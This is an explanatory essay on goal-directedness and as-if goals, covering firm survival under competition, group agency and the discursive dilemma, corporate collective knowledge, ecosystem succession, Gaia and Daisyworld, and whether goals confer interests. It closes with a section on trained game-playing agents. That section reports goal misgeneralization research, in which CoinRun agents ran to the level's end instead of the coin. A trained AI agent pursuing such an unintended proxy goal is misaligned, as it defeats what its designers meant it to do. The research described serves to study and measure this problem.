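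Alchian argued that a firm survives if its profits are positive, which requires only that it do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. This is a weaker claim than the one economists often cite him for, that surviving firms behave as if they maximized profit.

He imagined thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has gas stations, so an economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will soon be. If the gas supplies move to another road, she can predict that stranded travelers there will start moving again, even though nobody has changed routes.

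The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose half the bakeries in a city each employ ten bakers and spend $200 a day on machinery, while the other half employ six and spend $600. At a wage of $100 a day, both kinds spend $1,200 a day in total. If the wage rises to $120, costs rise to $1,400 for the first kind and $1,320 for the second. If each bakery now takes in $1,350 a day, the first kind loses $50 a day and eventually closes. The average number of bakers per bakery falls from eight to six, although every owner could truthfully tell a researcher that she never adjusts her staff. Like the prediction that green beetles will spread, the predicted fall in the average concerns the population and doesn't imply that any member will change.

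Alchian thought that real firms copy what successful firms seem to have in common, rather than acting at random. He explained customary margins this way, and noted that firms sometimes innovate by copying badly. He regarded imitation, innovation and profit as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Firms also learn by trial and error, but he compared this to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but might have to climb down again to reach the top of the mound. Natural selection faces a similar problem, which is why the giraffe's nerve takes such a roundabout route.

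### Friedman's billiard player

In 1953, Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that firms behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products and chose the most profitable course. He compared them to an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the equations for the paths of the balls and could solve them instantly. Nobody thinks the player does this, but he wouldn't be an expert unless his shots were about as good as the ones calculated from the equations. Friedman argued that, likewise, firms that fell far short of the most profitable course would lose money and shrink. He thought economists should judge the hypothesis by its predictions, which he said had held up in countless applications, rather than by asking managers how they made decisions.

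The comparison works best when conditions are stable. The billiard player learned on level tables, so if somebody tilts the table slightly, he will miss until he has practiced, while a player who really solved equations could allow for the slope at once. The heating controller with forty fixed rules had the same weakness. A firm whose habits suit present conditions may look exactly like a maximizer until a new tax or technology arrives, and people most want economists to make predictions when such changes happen.

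A firm's long life is also weaker evidence of good decisions than it seems. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if their heirs took over, a dozen or so would remain after a thousand years. We can't tell whether a century-old company has been skillful or lucky without knowing how many companies started when it did.

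### Where the competition comes from

The economist Edith Penrose replied to Alchian in 1952. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she objected that comparing firms to organisms leaves out human motives and decisions. She also thought the comparison made the growth of large firms seem natural and even inevitable. She quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had likened such growth to producing a splendid rose by sacrificing the buds around it.

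Penrose also asked what generates competition if people aren't seeking profits. According to HET Website, Alchian answered that she had confused intended profits with actual profits, and that only actual profits determine who survives. He was right about survival, but this only partly answers her question. Birds eat brown beetles whatever the green beetles are trying to do, but a badly run bakery is in danger only if somebody opens or expands a better one, and people usually do that because they hope to make money. Even Gode and Sunder's random traders did consistently well only when they were barred from trading at a loss.

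Israel Kirzner added in 1962 that prices depend on what firms do. If every bakery in town is wasteful, bread may be expensive enough for wasteful bakeries to stay profitable.

Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) revisits a critique by Sidney Winter, who tried in 1964 to identify when competition could select maximizers. One condition is surely that firms keep their habits for a while. If a bakery chose its prices at random every morning, yesterday's profit would not help us predict tomorrow's, and competition would have no successful pricing policy to preserve.

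### When maximizing profit is fatal

Firms that maximize profit may not even be the ones that survive. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) model firms whose earnings vary at random and which fail if their capital runs out. Profit here means the total that investors can expect to receive, with later payments counting for less. A firm with little capital maximizes profit by keeping its earnings as protection against losses. Above a certain level of capital, an extra dollar is worth more paid out to investors than kept in the firm, so the firm pays out everything beyond that level.

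A simplified example shows why this makes failure certain. Suppose that each year a firm gains $1 million with probability 0.6 and loses $1 million with probability 0.4, and that its most profitable policy is to pay out anything above $3 million. Whenever the firm has $3 million, there is a 6.4 percent chance (0.4³) that it will lose money for the next three years and fail. Since its capital never exceeds $3 million, it will eventually have three such years in a row. If it kept all its earnings instead, its chance of ever failing would be (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30 percent. It would also have some chance of surviving forever if it paid a steady dividend of less than its average earnings of $200,000 a year.

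Dutta and Radner prove that in their model a profit-maximizing firm eventually fails with probability 1. If new firms vary enough in their behavior, almost none of the firms left after a long time will have been maximizing profit. Investors in the failed firms still got the policy with the highest expected return. But if bankruptcy is what removes firms, the survivors will tend to be good at avoiding bankruptcy, which is a different goal from maximizing profit.

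Blume and Easley (2002) find more support for Friedman in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. In one of their models, firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings, and profit-maximizing firms drive out less profitable ones whose owners are equally patient. But prices and the relative profitability of different technologies change as some firms grow and others shrink, so the economy may never settle into the textbook equilibrium. When firms can also raise money from outside investors, investors with mistaken expectations may grow richer and keep badly run firms in business.

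Blume and Easley agree with the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who argued that if we believe in profit maximization because competition punishes departures from it, we should assume the competition itself and work out what follows, which will be profit maximization only in certain circumstances. This seems right. The as-if defense supports predictions about how an industry will change when wages or taxes rise, provided that better firms can expand and that habits last. It gives much less support to predictions about a particular firm, and it isn't evidence that the firm's managers had profit in mind.

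### Inside the firm

These models treat a firm much as biologists treat a beetle. Penrose studied a firm from the inside, spending the summer of 1954 at the Hercules Powder Company, a large chemical manufacturer. Langlois (2024) explains in *Edith Penrose* that she distinguished a firm from a market because a firm was an administrative organization that made plans and carried them out. During the Second World War, Hercules had developed a cellulose gum to replace an unavailable lubricant. The company was sure the gum had other uses but didn't know what they were, so it advertised in the trade press, asking customers to suggest some.

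This looks a lot like an intention in Bratman's sense. Hercules had settled on selling the gum and left part of the plan, who would buy it and why, to be filled in later. Neither a fig wasp nor a tin market does anything similar. But perhaps only the managers had the intention, and "Hercules" was just shorthand for them.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that a company can itself be an agent. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has aims for how they should be, and acts on both. Their simplest example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. List (2021) counts corporations, courts and states among the organized collectives that can function as agents with goals.

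A firm has procedures for accepting a claim, adopting a goal and giving somebody the job of pursuing it. A tin market has a price, but no procedure for concluding that tin is scarce or deciding that hospitals should get it first. Even if every member of a group is rational, their combined choices may be inconsistent, as Rosa and Tom's shopping showed. To act as one agent, a company has to deal with such inconsistencies.

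### Three directors and a contradiction

Suppose a bakery company's policy is to open a new shop if and only if local demand is strong and the company can afford the loan. Its three directors vote on each condition and on whether to open the shop.

| | Is demand strong? | Can we afford the loan? | Should we open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raj | Yes | No | No |
| Paula | No | Yes | No |
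| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

Requiring a larger majority doesn't help. Two directors believe demand is strong, two believe the loan is affordable, and two believe at least one of these is false. If two votes are enough for the company to accept a statement, it must accept all three, which is a contradiction. If two votes aren't enough, and the company has to take a position on everything, it must accept the opposite of each statement. It then holds that demand is weak and the loan is unaffordable, but also that both conditions for opening the shop are met.

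List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. If a procedure treats all members alike and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question, it can't give complete and consistent answers for every combination of votes that consistent members might cast.

To hold a consistent view on all three questions, the company must therefore depart from the majority of its directors on at least one. If the directors vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, the company opens a shop that two of the three oppose. If they vote only on the conclusion, the company has no answer when its bank asks whether it can afford the loan. They could also look at the contradictory result and decide which majority to overrule.

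The directors may not notice the problem until it is too late to avoid. They might have justified an advertising campaign in January by agreeing that demand was strong, and told the bank in March that the company could afford a loan. When they discuss the shop in June, they must either open it or take back something the company has already said and acted on.

### Whose judgment is it?

List and Pettit conclude that a company's judgments can't be worked out from its members' judgments one question at a time. Someone who knows only that two directors oppose opening the shop can't tell whether the company will open it. She also needs to know how the directors voted on the other questions and which procedure they use.

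A critic can reply that these are still only three people following a rule. Anyone who knows the votes and the rule can work out the decision without assuming that the company thinks. Rules often give results that nobody voted for. If the judges at a baking contest award points, the winner may be a cake that none of them put first, but this doesn't mean the scoring system has a preference of its own. And when the directors notice that their votes conflict, this happens in their own heads. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts group agency with an account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, that starts from how individuals synchronize their intentions.

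The critic is right that the dilemma alone doesn't show that the company is an agent. But the company, unlike the scoreboard, acts on the result. It signs a lease and hires staff, and Paula, who still thinks demand is weak, orders flour on the assumption that it is strong. If the landlord pulls out and Raj resigns, we can predict that the company will look for another building, even if we don't know who will do it. Bennett's unity condition allows us to explain behavior by a goal here, because the lease, the flour and the second search have little in common except that they are all for the shop.

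A defender can add that describing the rule doesn't show that the company has no judgments, just as describing Paula's neurons doesn't show that she has none. The comparison is imperfect, because directors have opinions about the shop and neurons don't. With a company, we can always try to explain what happened by what its members thought, and sometimes that explanation will be better. If Ines pushed the shop through because her brother owned the building, we learn more from that than from hearing that the company believed there was local demand.

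On Searle's view, the company's beliefs would be as-if at best unless the company itself were conscious. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) tentatively argues that group agents are not conscious. List draws on integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how far a system integrates information as a whole. List still regards them as agents, so on this view something can have goals of its own without feeling anything.

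### What a bank can know

Courts can't leave the question open, because companies are sometimes charged with crimes that require a guilty state of mind. One approach is to find a senior person whose state of mind counts as the company's. Some American courts have instead added together what different employees know, under the collective knowledge doctrine.

The best-known case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1987. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank didn't report the withdrawals at the time. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another a second part and another a third, then the bank knew them all. The jury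 convicted the bank, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their employees, and that a company knows the sum of what its employees know.

The offense also had to be willful, and the judge did not let the jury establish willfulness in the same way, by combining pieces that were each innocent. The jurors had to find either that some employee had acted willfully or that the bank as an organization had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty.

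The doctrine is a strange account of what an agent knows. Suppose a teller knows about the checks, a compliance officer knows the rule, and they never talk. No procedure at the bank has combined the two facts, so the bank will act as if it didn't know. Anyone who used the doctrine to predict whether the bank would file a report would get it wrong. Stich's safety engineer, Oscar, was in a similar position, but he could hardly have been expected to prove a new theorem, whereas a bank can teach its tellers the rule.

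The doctrine is therefore easier to defend as useful than as true, because it gives a company a reason to bring together what its employees know. Without it, a company could protect itself by making sure that no single employee knew enough to be guilty.

Even this defense assumes the company can respond to the threat of punishment. A bank's board can learn of the law, adopt a policy and have managers retrain the tellers. Fining the tin market for a shortage would be pointless, because it has no board or procedure for responding. Blaming the bank for organizational indifference also assumes it could have organized itself better. Corporate liability thus seems to depend on companies being agents in roughly List and Pettit's sense, even where the particular knowledge a court attributes to them is a legal fiction.

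Being responsible in this way doesn't give a bank interests that matter for their own sake. List thinks that lacking consciousness affects the normative status of group agents. If a bank feels nothing, a judge who worries that a fine is too harsh may need to consider only its shareholders, employees and customers.

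## Ecosystems and the Gaia hypothesis: do as-if goals give a system interests?

Many people think it would be wrong to drain a wetland even if nobody would miss it. One defense of this view is that the wetland has aims of its own, which draining it would defeat. This defense works only if ecosystems really have aims and if having aims is enough to make something matter morally. Ecologists have disagreed about the first point for more than a century.

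### The forest as an organism

In 1916 the American ecologist Frederic Clements described a plant community as an organism that grows up, matures and dies. When a fire clears a forest, weeds usually come first, then shrubs, and eventually trees, a sequence ecologists call succession. Clements thought each climate had one final community, the climax, and that succession led to it as growth leads an animal to adulthood. On his account, succession has both marks of goal-directedness: plasticity, because bare rock and a silted-up pond end as the same kind of forest, and persistence, because a burned forest grows back.

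In *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association*, Gleason (1926) denied that any such organism existed. Every plant scatters seeds, and a seed grows wherever it lands if the light, water and soil suit it. The vegetation in a place therefore depends on which seeds happen to arrive and which of them can live there. Gleason concluded that a plant association, a patch of fairly uniform vegetation, was "not an organism, scarcely even a vegetational unit, but merely a coincidence".

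Some of his best evidence came from the forests on the Mississippi's floodplain. In southeastern Minnesota, each mile of forest looks just like the next. Farther downstream a few new species appear and a few old ones disappear, and after several hundred miles almost all the plants are different. No ecologist would put the two ends in the same association, but unlike a dog, which has a fairly definite edge, neither association has a clear boundary along the river.

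Gleason also imagined ponds that farmers had dug far from any natural water plants. The wind brings cattail seeds to one pond, and birds bring bulrushes or irises to others. After three or four years every pond looks different, although they had the same conditions. As they silt up, one may turn into a willow thicket and another into a grassy meadow. This is the reverse of plasticity, since the same starting point leads to different outcomes.

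Gleason knew that forests often recover, and he described a beech and maple forest in northern Michigan that did so after logging and brush fires. Fireweed, raspberries and elder took over for a few years, until young trees of the original kinds grew above them. But he pointed out that the weeds and shrubs might have lasted much longer if loggers had also cut all the forest near enough to supply seeds. A forest's recovery can therefore depend on other forest nearby, whereas a cut on a dog's leg heals whether or not there are other dogs around.

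The idea that a community is an organism survived this attack. John Phillips defended it in three articles in the 1930s. Arthur Tansley, in *The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts and Terms* (1935), thought the articles were open to attack "at almost every point". He proposed the word "ecosystem" instead, for the living things in a place together with their soil, water and climate. Unlike "organism", the new word did not imply something that grows up or has aims.

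In 1969 the American ecologist Eugene Odum revived the suggestion in "The Strategy of Ecosystem Development", which described succession as orderly and predictable. He thought its strategy was to gain as much protection as possible from disturbances. One of his measures compared what plants make by photosynthesis with what all the organisms use up in respiration. In a young forest production is greater, so wood accumulates, while in a mature forest the two are about equal.

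We can explain this without assuming a strategy. A bigger forest has more living tissue to maintain and more dead wood for fungi to rot, so it respires more. It stops growing when respiration catches up with production, just as water in a leaky barrel stops rising when the leak matches the flow from the tap. Odum's practical point doesn't depend on the word "strategy". People mostly want high yields, which come from young systems such as wheat fields, but they also rely on older systems for protection from floods and erosion.

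### Gaia and its Darwinian critics

In the 1970s the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis made a similar claim about the whole Earth. According to their Gaia hypothesis, living things regulate the planet's temperature and chemistry so that it stays fit for life. The hypothesis is attractive because the Earth has been habitable for about four billion years, even though the sun has grown steadily brighter, and life has helped to keep it so. Hermida and Okasha (2025) accept these facts in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, and ask whether life keeps the Earth habitable for its own benefit or whether the benefit is a lucky by-product.

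The biologist Ford Doolittle raised the main objection in a 1981 review of Lovelock's first book. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* quotes the review at length. Natural selection has shaped bees to work together to keep their hive at a good temperature. If Gaia evolved in the same way, Doolittle wrote, organisms that help maintain it must be more likely to leave offspring than those that don't.

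It is hard to see why natural selection would favor organisms that regulate the planet's temperature. Suppose that some algae release a gas that cools an overheated planet. Making the gas takes energy, and the cooling helps algae that don't make it just as much. The algae that don't make it will therefore multiply faster, as defectors can in a population of cooperators. Bees that cool their hive avoid this problem because a well-kept hive mostly benefits their own relatives, and because hives that overheat send out fewer new colonies.

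Richard Dawkins argued in the early 1980s that selection for a well-regulated planet would require many planets, most of them dead because their regulation had failed. Planets would also have to reproduce, so that the well-regulated ones could pass on the traits that kept them that way. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, says such criticisms have "bordered on parody", but Dawkins's point is fair, because an adaptation of the whole Earth would need a history of selection among planets.

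### Daisyworld

Lovelock replied with an imaginary planet, meant to show that a planet could regulate itself without foresight or planning by the organisms on it (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008, *Daisyworld*). Watson and Lovelock (1983) published the equations in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* and warned that they were modeling a fictional world, not the Earth.

Daisyworld has gray soil, no clouds and two species of daisy. Black daisies reflect 25 percent of the sunlight that falls on them, bare ground 50 percent and white daisies 75 percent. This share is called albedo. A patch of black daisies is therefore warmer than bare ground, and a patch of white ones is cooler. Both species grow at a rate β that depends on the temperature T of their own patch, in degrees Celsius:

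β = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²

Growth is fastest at 22.5 degrees and stops at 5 and 40. If a species covers a share α of the planet and a share x is still bare, then

rate of change of α = α × (xβ − 0.3)

where 0.3 is the death rate. A species spreads when xβ is more than 0.3 and shrinks when it is less.

Both species compete for the same bare ground, so they can both hold steady only if they grow equally fast. Since black daisies are always warmer than white ones, the black daisies must be too warm by exactly as much as the white ones are too cool. With the value that Watson and Lovelock chose for the heat flow between the patches, the patches differ by 10 degrees, so the black daisies settle at 27.5 degrees and the white ones at 17.5. At those temperatures β is 0.918, so x is 0.3/0.918, or about 0.33, and daisies cover the other 67 percent of the planet.

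Wood and colleagues report that both species survive while the sun's brightness is between 0.75 and 1.38 times its standard value. Solving the equations at three points in that range gives these results:

| Sun's brightness | Black daisies | White daisies | Average temperature | Without daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 55% | 12% | 25 °C | 11 °C |
| 1.0 | 27% | 40% | 22 °C | 27 °C |
| 1.2 | 10% | 57% | 20 °C | 41 °C |

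As its sun brightens, Daisyworld cools by about five degrees, whereas a lifeless planet would warm by 30. Black patches stay at 27.5 degrees, bare ground at 22.5 and white patches at 17.5, so a brighter sun changes only how much of the planet each one covers. The average temperature falls because white daisies replace black ones.

The planet also recovers from disturbances. If a disease kills half the white daisies, the planet absorbs more sunlight and warms. The extra warmth slows the growth of the black daisies, which were already too hot, and helps the white ones, which were too cool, until the old proportions return. By the standard of persistence and plasticity, Daisyworld is directed toward a steady temperature.

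Yet Watson and Lovelock write that "no physically real reference temperature exists within the system". Unlike a thermostat with its dial, Daisyworld has nothing that compares the planet's temperature with a target. The 22.5 degrees built into the growth curve is the temperature at which a daisy grows best, and *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld* points out that the planet as a whole is not held there.

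Other versions of the model give further reason to think that if Daisyworld has a goal, it is stability rather than the welfare of daisies. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes the two species as reins that pull the temperature in opposite directions. Without the white daisies, the black ones still steady the temperature somewhat, but by heating the planet until their own growth suffers. Watson and Lovelock also tried a version in which white clouds form above the black daisies, so that black daisies cool the planet. The white daisies die out, and the black ones steady the temperature by making the planet too cold for themselves. The temperature is still regulated in both cases because growth falls off on either side of the best temperature, whether the daisies warm the planet or cool it.

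The planet's ability to recover is also limited. If the sun keeps brightening, the black daisies disappear, and the white ones survive alone until the sun's brightness reaches about 1.56. Then they die too, and the average temperature jumps from about 31 degrees to 62. Dimming the sun slightly doesn't bring them back, because the bare ground is far too hot for a new daisy. The model's equations imply that the sun has to dim to about 1.2 before white daisies can start growing again.

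Daisyworld is a good answer to the claim that regulation requires a planner, but a weaker answer to Doolittle and Dawkins, because in the original model a daisy changes its own temperature and the planet's in the same direction. When the planet is too hot, white daisies do better than black ones by keeping themselves cool, which also cools the planet. The algae that release a cooling gas get no such benefit themselves. Wood and colleagues call the original model a special case, of a kind that is not especially common in the real world.

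Even small changes to the daisies can interrupt the regulation. *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld* adds a gray daisy that reflects exactly as much light as bare ground. As the sun brightens, the gray daisies crowd out the black and white ones for a time, and the planet warms as it would without life. With the original model's numbers, this lasts only from 20 to 25 degrees, when white daisies can start growing again.

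### Selection by survival alone

Doolittle later became Gaia's best-known Darwinian defender. *Darwinizing Gaia* (Doolittle, 2025) still agrees that the Earth doesn't reproduce. Most ecosystems don't reproduce in the usual sense either. Doolittle takes this point from Godfrey-Smith, who wrote that if there are too many parents there are no parents at all. The plants and animals in a new pond, for example, may come from a dozen older ponds, so the new community has no particular parent to resemble.

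Doolittle proposes that selection can work through survival as well as reproduction. Suppose life happens to steady the climate on half of 1,000 inhabited planets. In each million years, life has a 1 percent chance of dying out on a steady planet and a 2 percent chance on the others. After 100 million years, about 183 of the steady planets and 66 of the others will still have life. The steady planets' share will have risen from half to nearly three quarters, although no planet has reproduced.

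Hermida and Okasha accept this as a real form of natural selection. They also accept that a trait can begin as a by-product and later acquire a function. For example, selection might favor animals that leave home before they breed, perhaps because this prevents inbreeding, and their species would then spread over a wider area as a by-product. If widespread species are less likely to go extinct, a wide range can later acquire a function for the species.

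But selection requires a population, and we have only one Earth. Hermida and Okasha explain why this matters with Sober's example of a class of schoolchildren who are all good at music. If the school admitted only children who had passed a difficult music exam, that explains why the class contains these children rather than others, but not why any one of them is musical. We need a different kind of explanation for that, such as years of lessons. Selection among planets would be like the exam. An account of how one planet changed and survived is like the lessons, and it may be true and interesting without being about selection.

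The idea is also hard to test because we have only one planet to study. If a coin that may be slightly biased toward heads lands heads on its only toss, nobody can tell whether the bias made any difference. Likewise, life on Earth may have lasted because of its effects on the climate, or it may just have been lucky.

Doolittle answers that there was once a population. All known life descends from the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), which must have lived among other cells whose descendants all died out. Doolittle thinks LUCA's descendants had advantages over these rivals. Their shared genetic code let them acquire useful genes from one another, and their shared biochemistry meant that most of them could be food for something else.

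This is plausible, but Hermida and Okasha reply that any rivals disappeared very early, while most of the features the Gaia hypothesis is supposed to explain appeared much later, so competition with those rivals can't have selected for them.

Tim Lenton and colleagues have suggested a mechanism that doesn't require rivals. They borrow it from the homeostat, a machine built by the cybernetician Ross Ashby. Whenever one of its variables left a set range, the homeostat kept rewiring itself at random until it reached a stable arrangement. Life on Earth might work similarly. If organisms damage their environment badly enough, most of them die and the survivors form a new arrangement, which lasts if it happens to be stable.

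Hermida and Okasha object that this isn't Darwinian selection, and that nothing makes the next arrangement better for life than the last. They are right on both counts, but something can be goal-directed without being Darwinian, as a torpedo is. The problem is that the goal is too easy to meet. Ashby chose the range in which his machine had to stay, whereas the Earth's arrangements only have to last. Anything that has lasted a long time, such as a mountain, has achieved that goal.

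### From having goals to having interests

Some philosophers have thought that the goals of living things, even those that feel nothing, are enough to matter morally. In 1978 Kenneth Goodpaster argued that everything alive deserves moral consideration. A tree grows toward the light, seals its wounds and sends roots toward water. A drought is therefore bad for the tree itself, and not only for the person who owns it. In general terms, the argument has three steps:

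1. If a thing has goals, events can go well or badly for it.
2. If events can go well or badly for a thing, it has a good of its own, and so it has interests.
3. If a thing has interests, we should take them into account for its own sake.

The second step uses "interest" in the sense in which vitamins are in a baby's interest although the baby has never heard of them. Water is in the tree's interest in this sense, even if the tree takes no interest in anything. Goodpaster also separated whether something counts morally from how much it counts, so someone who accepts that grass counts can still think it's fine to mow a lawn. He was willing to extend his conclusion beyond organisms, and he cited early work on Gaia as a reason to think the whole biosphere might count.

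In 1988, Harley Cahen argued against extending this reasoning to ecosystems. He was sympathetic to the idea that plants have goals and therefore interests, but he thought an ecosystem's stability was usually a by-product of what its members do for themselves, and by-products don't give rise to interests. Hermida and Okasha give the example of an earthworm, which burrows through the soil for its own purposes. Its burrowing lets in air, which helps microbes and eventually allows more kinds of plants to grow, but it did not evolve for the sake of plant diversity.

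Cahen's point holds even if ecosystems are more tightly organized than Gleason thought. *Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems* emphasizes that they are not jumbles of self-sufficient individuals. On islands that hurricanes often strike, for instance, the most important species of tree may evolve a thicker trunk and grow close to the ground, which helps the whole ecosystem withstand storms. Conservationists can rely on this stability. But the trunks became thicker because trees with thin ones blew down, and that would have happened even if the rest of the ecosystem had gained nothing.

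Cahen allowed that an ecosystem could have goals of its own if selection had acted on whole communities. His conclusion therefore depends on the same evidence as the dispute over Gaia, and that evidence is missing for most ecosystems. A defender of ecosystems might say that his requirement is too strict. On the organizational account, function depends on how the parts of a system support one another now, and many species in a wetland depend on one another.

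On this reply, it is hard to say what would be bad for the wetland. When a pond silts up and becomes a meadow, we could say that the ecosystem has died or that it has grown up. Clements could choose between these because he believed that each climate had a single adult form. Without one, we can say that the change is bad for the fish and good for the grass, but it isn't clear that there is anything else it could be good or bad for. Critics have also pointed out that if anything that keeps itself going has interests, candle flames and hurricanes may have them.

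### If a wetland, why not a thermostat?

John Basl's challenge applies to trees as much as to ecosystems. If a tree has interests because it has goals, then artifacts with goals should have interests too. A homing torpedo corrects its course, and the heating controller that switched to a heat pump when the boiler failed achieved the same result by different means. But hardly anyone thinks we wrong a torpedo by not giving it a target.

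Basl and Ronald Sandler used synthetic organisms to test the natural answer that an artifact's goals belong to the people who made it. Suppose a laboratory builds a bacterium from chemicals to digest plastic. It feeds, repairs itself and divides like any other bacterium. If a natural bacterium has a good of its own, it would be strange to deny that this one does just because somebody designed it for a purpose. So being designed for a purpose can't be what excludes the torpedo. Dennett's survival robot, built to protect a sleeping owner, supports the same conclusion about thoughts.

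A defender of trees could draw the line at self-maintenance, since the synthetic bacterium maintains itself while the navy has to repair the torpedo. But this replaces goals with self-maintenance, and a flame maintains itself too, so it would count again. The defender could require both goals and self-maintenance, or could add that the thing must be alive. Each addition brings the criterion closer to the list of things that biologists call organisms, but goals then explain less of why a tree matters. The defender needs a further reason why only the goals of living things count.

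Basl concludes that we should give up the view that everything alive matters for its own sake. Someone could instead accept that torpedoes have interests but hold that these are too slight to affect what anybody should do. That position is consistent, but if even torpedoes have interests, showing that a wetland has them would do little to protect it.

### The view that only feeling counts

Many philosophers reject the argument's third step because they think something's interests matter for its own sake only if it is sentient, meaning it can have good or bad experiences. Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings rather than ecosystems* defends this view against the conservationist Aldo Leopold, who judged actions by whether they tended to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community".

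The two views can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose sailors once left goats on an island, and the goats are now eating a rare shrub to extinction. Leopold's test seems to favor shooting the goats. If only sentient beings count, the goats' lives weigh against shooting them, and the shrub's survival matters only if some person or animal would be better off for it.

Goodpaster thought this gave feeling too much importance. Pain evolved because it helped animals avoid threats to their lives, and he took this to suggest that the capacity to feel serves something more basic, which trees have as well. But we can't tell why something matters just from why it evolved. Our ears may have evolved to detect predators and prey, and it doesn't follow that music matters only to the extent that it helps us stay alive. Unlike goals alone, sentience also explains how a setback can matter to the thing that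 suffers it, as when a dog minds being thirsty.

Someone who accepts this can still object to draining the wetland, because birds would lose their nests and people downstream might lose protection from floods. They would find it harder to object to bulldozing a remote valley where only moss lives. They might say the valley is worth preserving for its own sake, as an old painting is, because it is beautiful and irreplaceable. People often speak of intrinsic value in this sense, which doesn't imply that the painting or the valley has interests.

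The law can protect natural things without settling whether they have goals or interests. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, after a campaign of more than a century by Māori who regard the river as an ancestor. Two guardians act on the river's behalf, one nominated by the government and one by the Māori groups with interests in it. They can go to court over pollution without claiming that the river has a goal such as reaching the sea, just as companies and ships have long been able to sue or be sued in their own names without anyone having to show that a ship wants anything.

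## Game-playing programs and other trained agents: measuring goal-directedness

Anyone who uses a trained program has a practical reason to ask what it will try to do, even if the program has no interests of its own. Unlike a thermostat, it usually has no dial that shows its goal.

Many game-playing programs learn by reinforcement. The program, which researchers call an agent, starts by moving more or less at random. When it does what the engineers want, such as winning a point, it receives a number called a reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights in the agent's neural network, which often number in the millions, to make moves that led to reward more likely. After training, the agent can run without the reward, and the network need not contain a description of what the engineers were rewarding.

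### What a reward leaves open

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents dodged as skillfully as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, which nobody had meant to reward.

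In the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" describe the same successful runs, so the reward was the same for either goal. Similarly, "catch flies" and "catch black dots" describe the same snaps by the frog in Fodor's pond. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go to the coin.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a mouse-shaped agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, although its training had never rewarded color over shape. They also rewarded an agent for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was always useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

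In each case the researchers could see what the agent was doing because they had designed a test that revealed it. It would be useful to have a measure of how strongly an agent's behavior supports a given goal.

### Scoring a mouse

The agent-versus-device comparison gave the odds that a moving triangle was pursuing one of a few balloons. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead score how goal-directed a system is toward a particular goal. Like Dennett, they judge the attribution of a goal by how well it predicts what the system does.

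Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally often the left and the right. The mouse can see which end has the cheese and heads for it with probability 0.8. To measure how well "it wants the cheese" predicts this, we need to know what a mouse that wanted cheese would do, which depends on how good it is at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every possible level of success. For each level, they take the most random (highest-entropy) behavior that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its success. They call the resulting measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

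In the corridor, each of these predictions says that the mouse will head for the cheese with some fixed probability. The one that best fits our mouse is 0.8. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what the mouse actually did, minus the same average for a coin toss:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

ln 0.5 = −0.69

MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, because the best prediction is then certain and correct every time. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. For an agent that makes several decisions, the general formula is

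MEG = max E[Σ (ln p(d) − ln(1/n))]

where p(d) is the probability that a prediction gives to decision d, n is the number of options the agent had, and E is the average over what the agent really does. The sum covers all its decisions, and "max" means that we use whichever prediction fits best.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that the measure has three properties. First, the score stays the same if we multiply the utility function by any number except zero or add a constant to it, so it doesn't matter whether cheese is worth 1 or 100. Second, the score is 0 for an agent that acts at random and can't exceed the sum of ln n over the agent's decisions, where n is the number of options in each decision. An agent reaches this limit if it always takes the one best option. Third, the score is 0 for a goal that the agent's decisions cannot affect. The upper limit grows with the number of decisions,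 so a mouse that got ten two-option choices right would score 6.9, ten times the score for one choice. This means we would have ten times as much evidence that the mouse wanted the cheese, not that it would want the cheese ten times as much.

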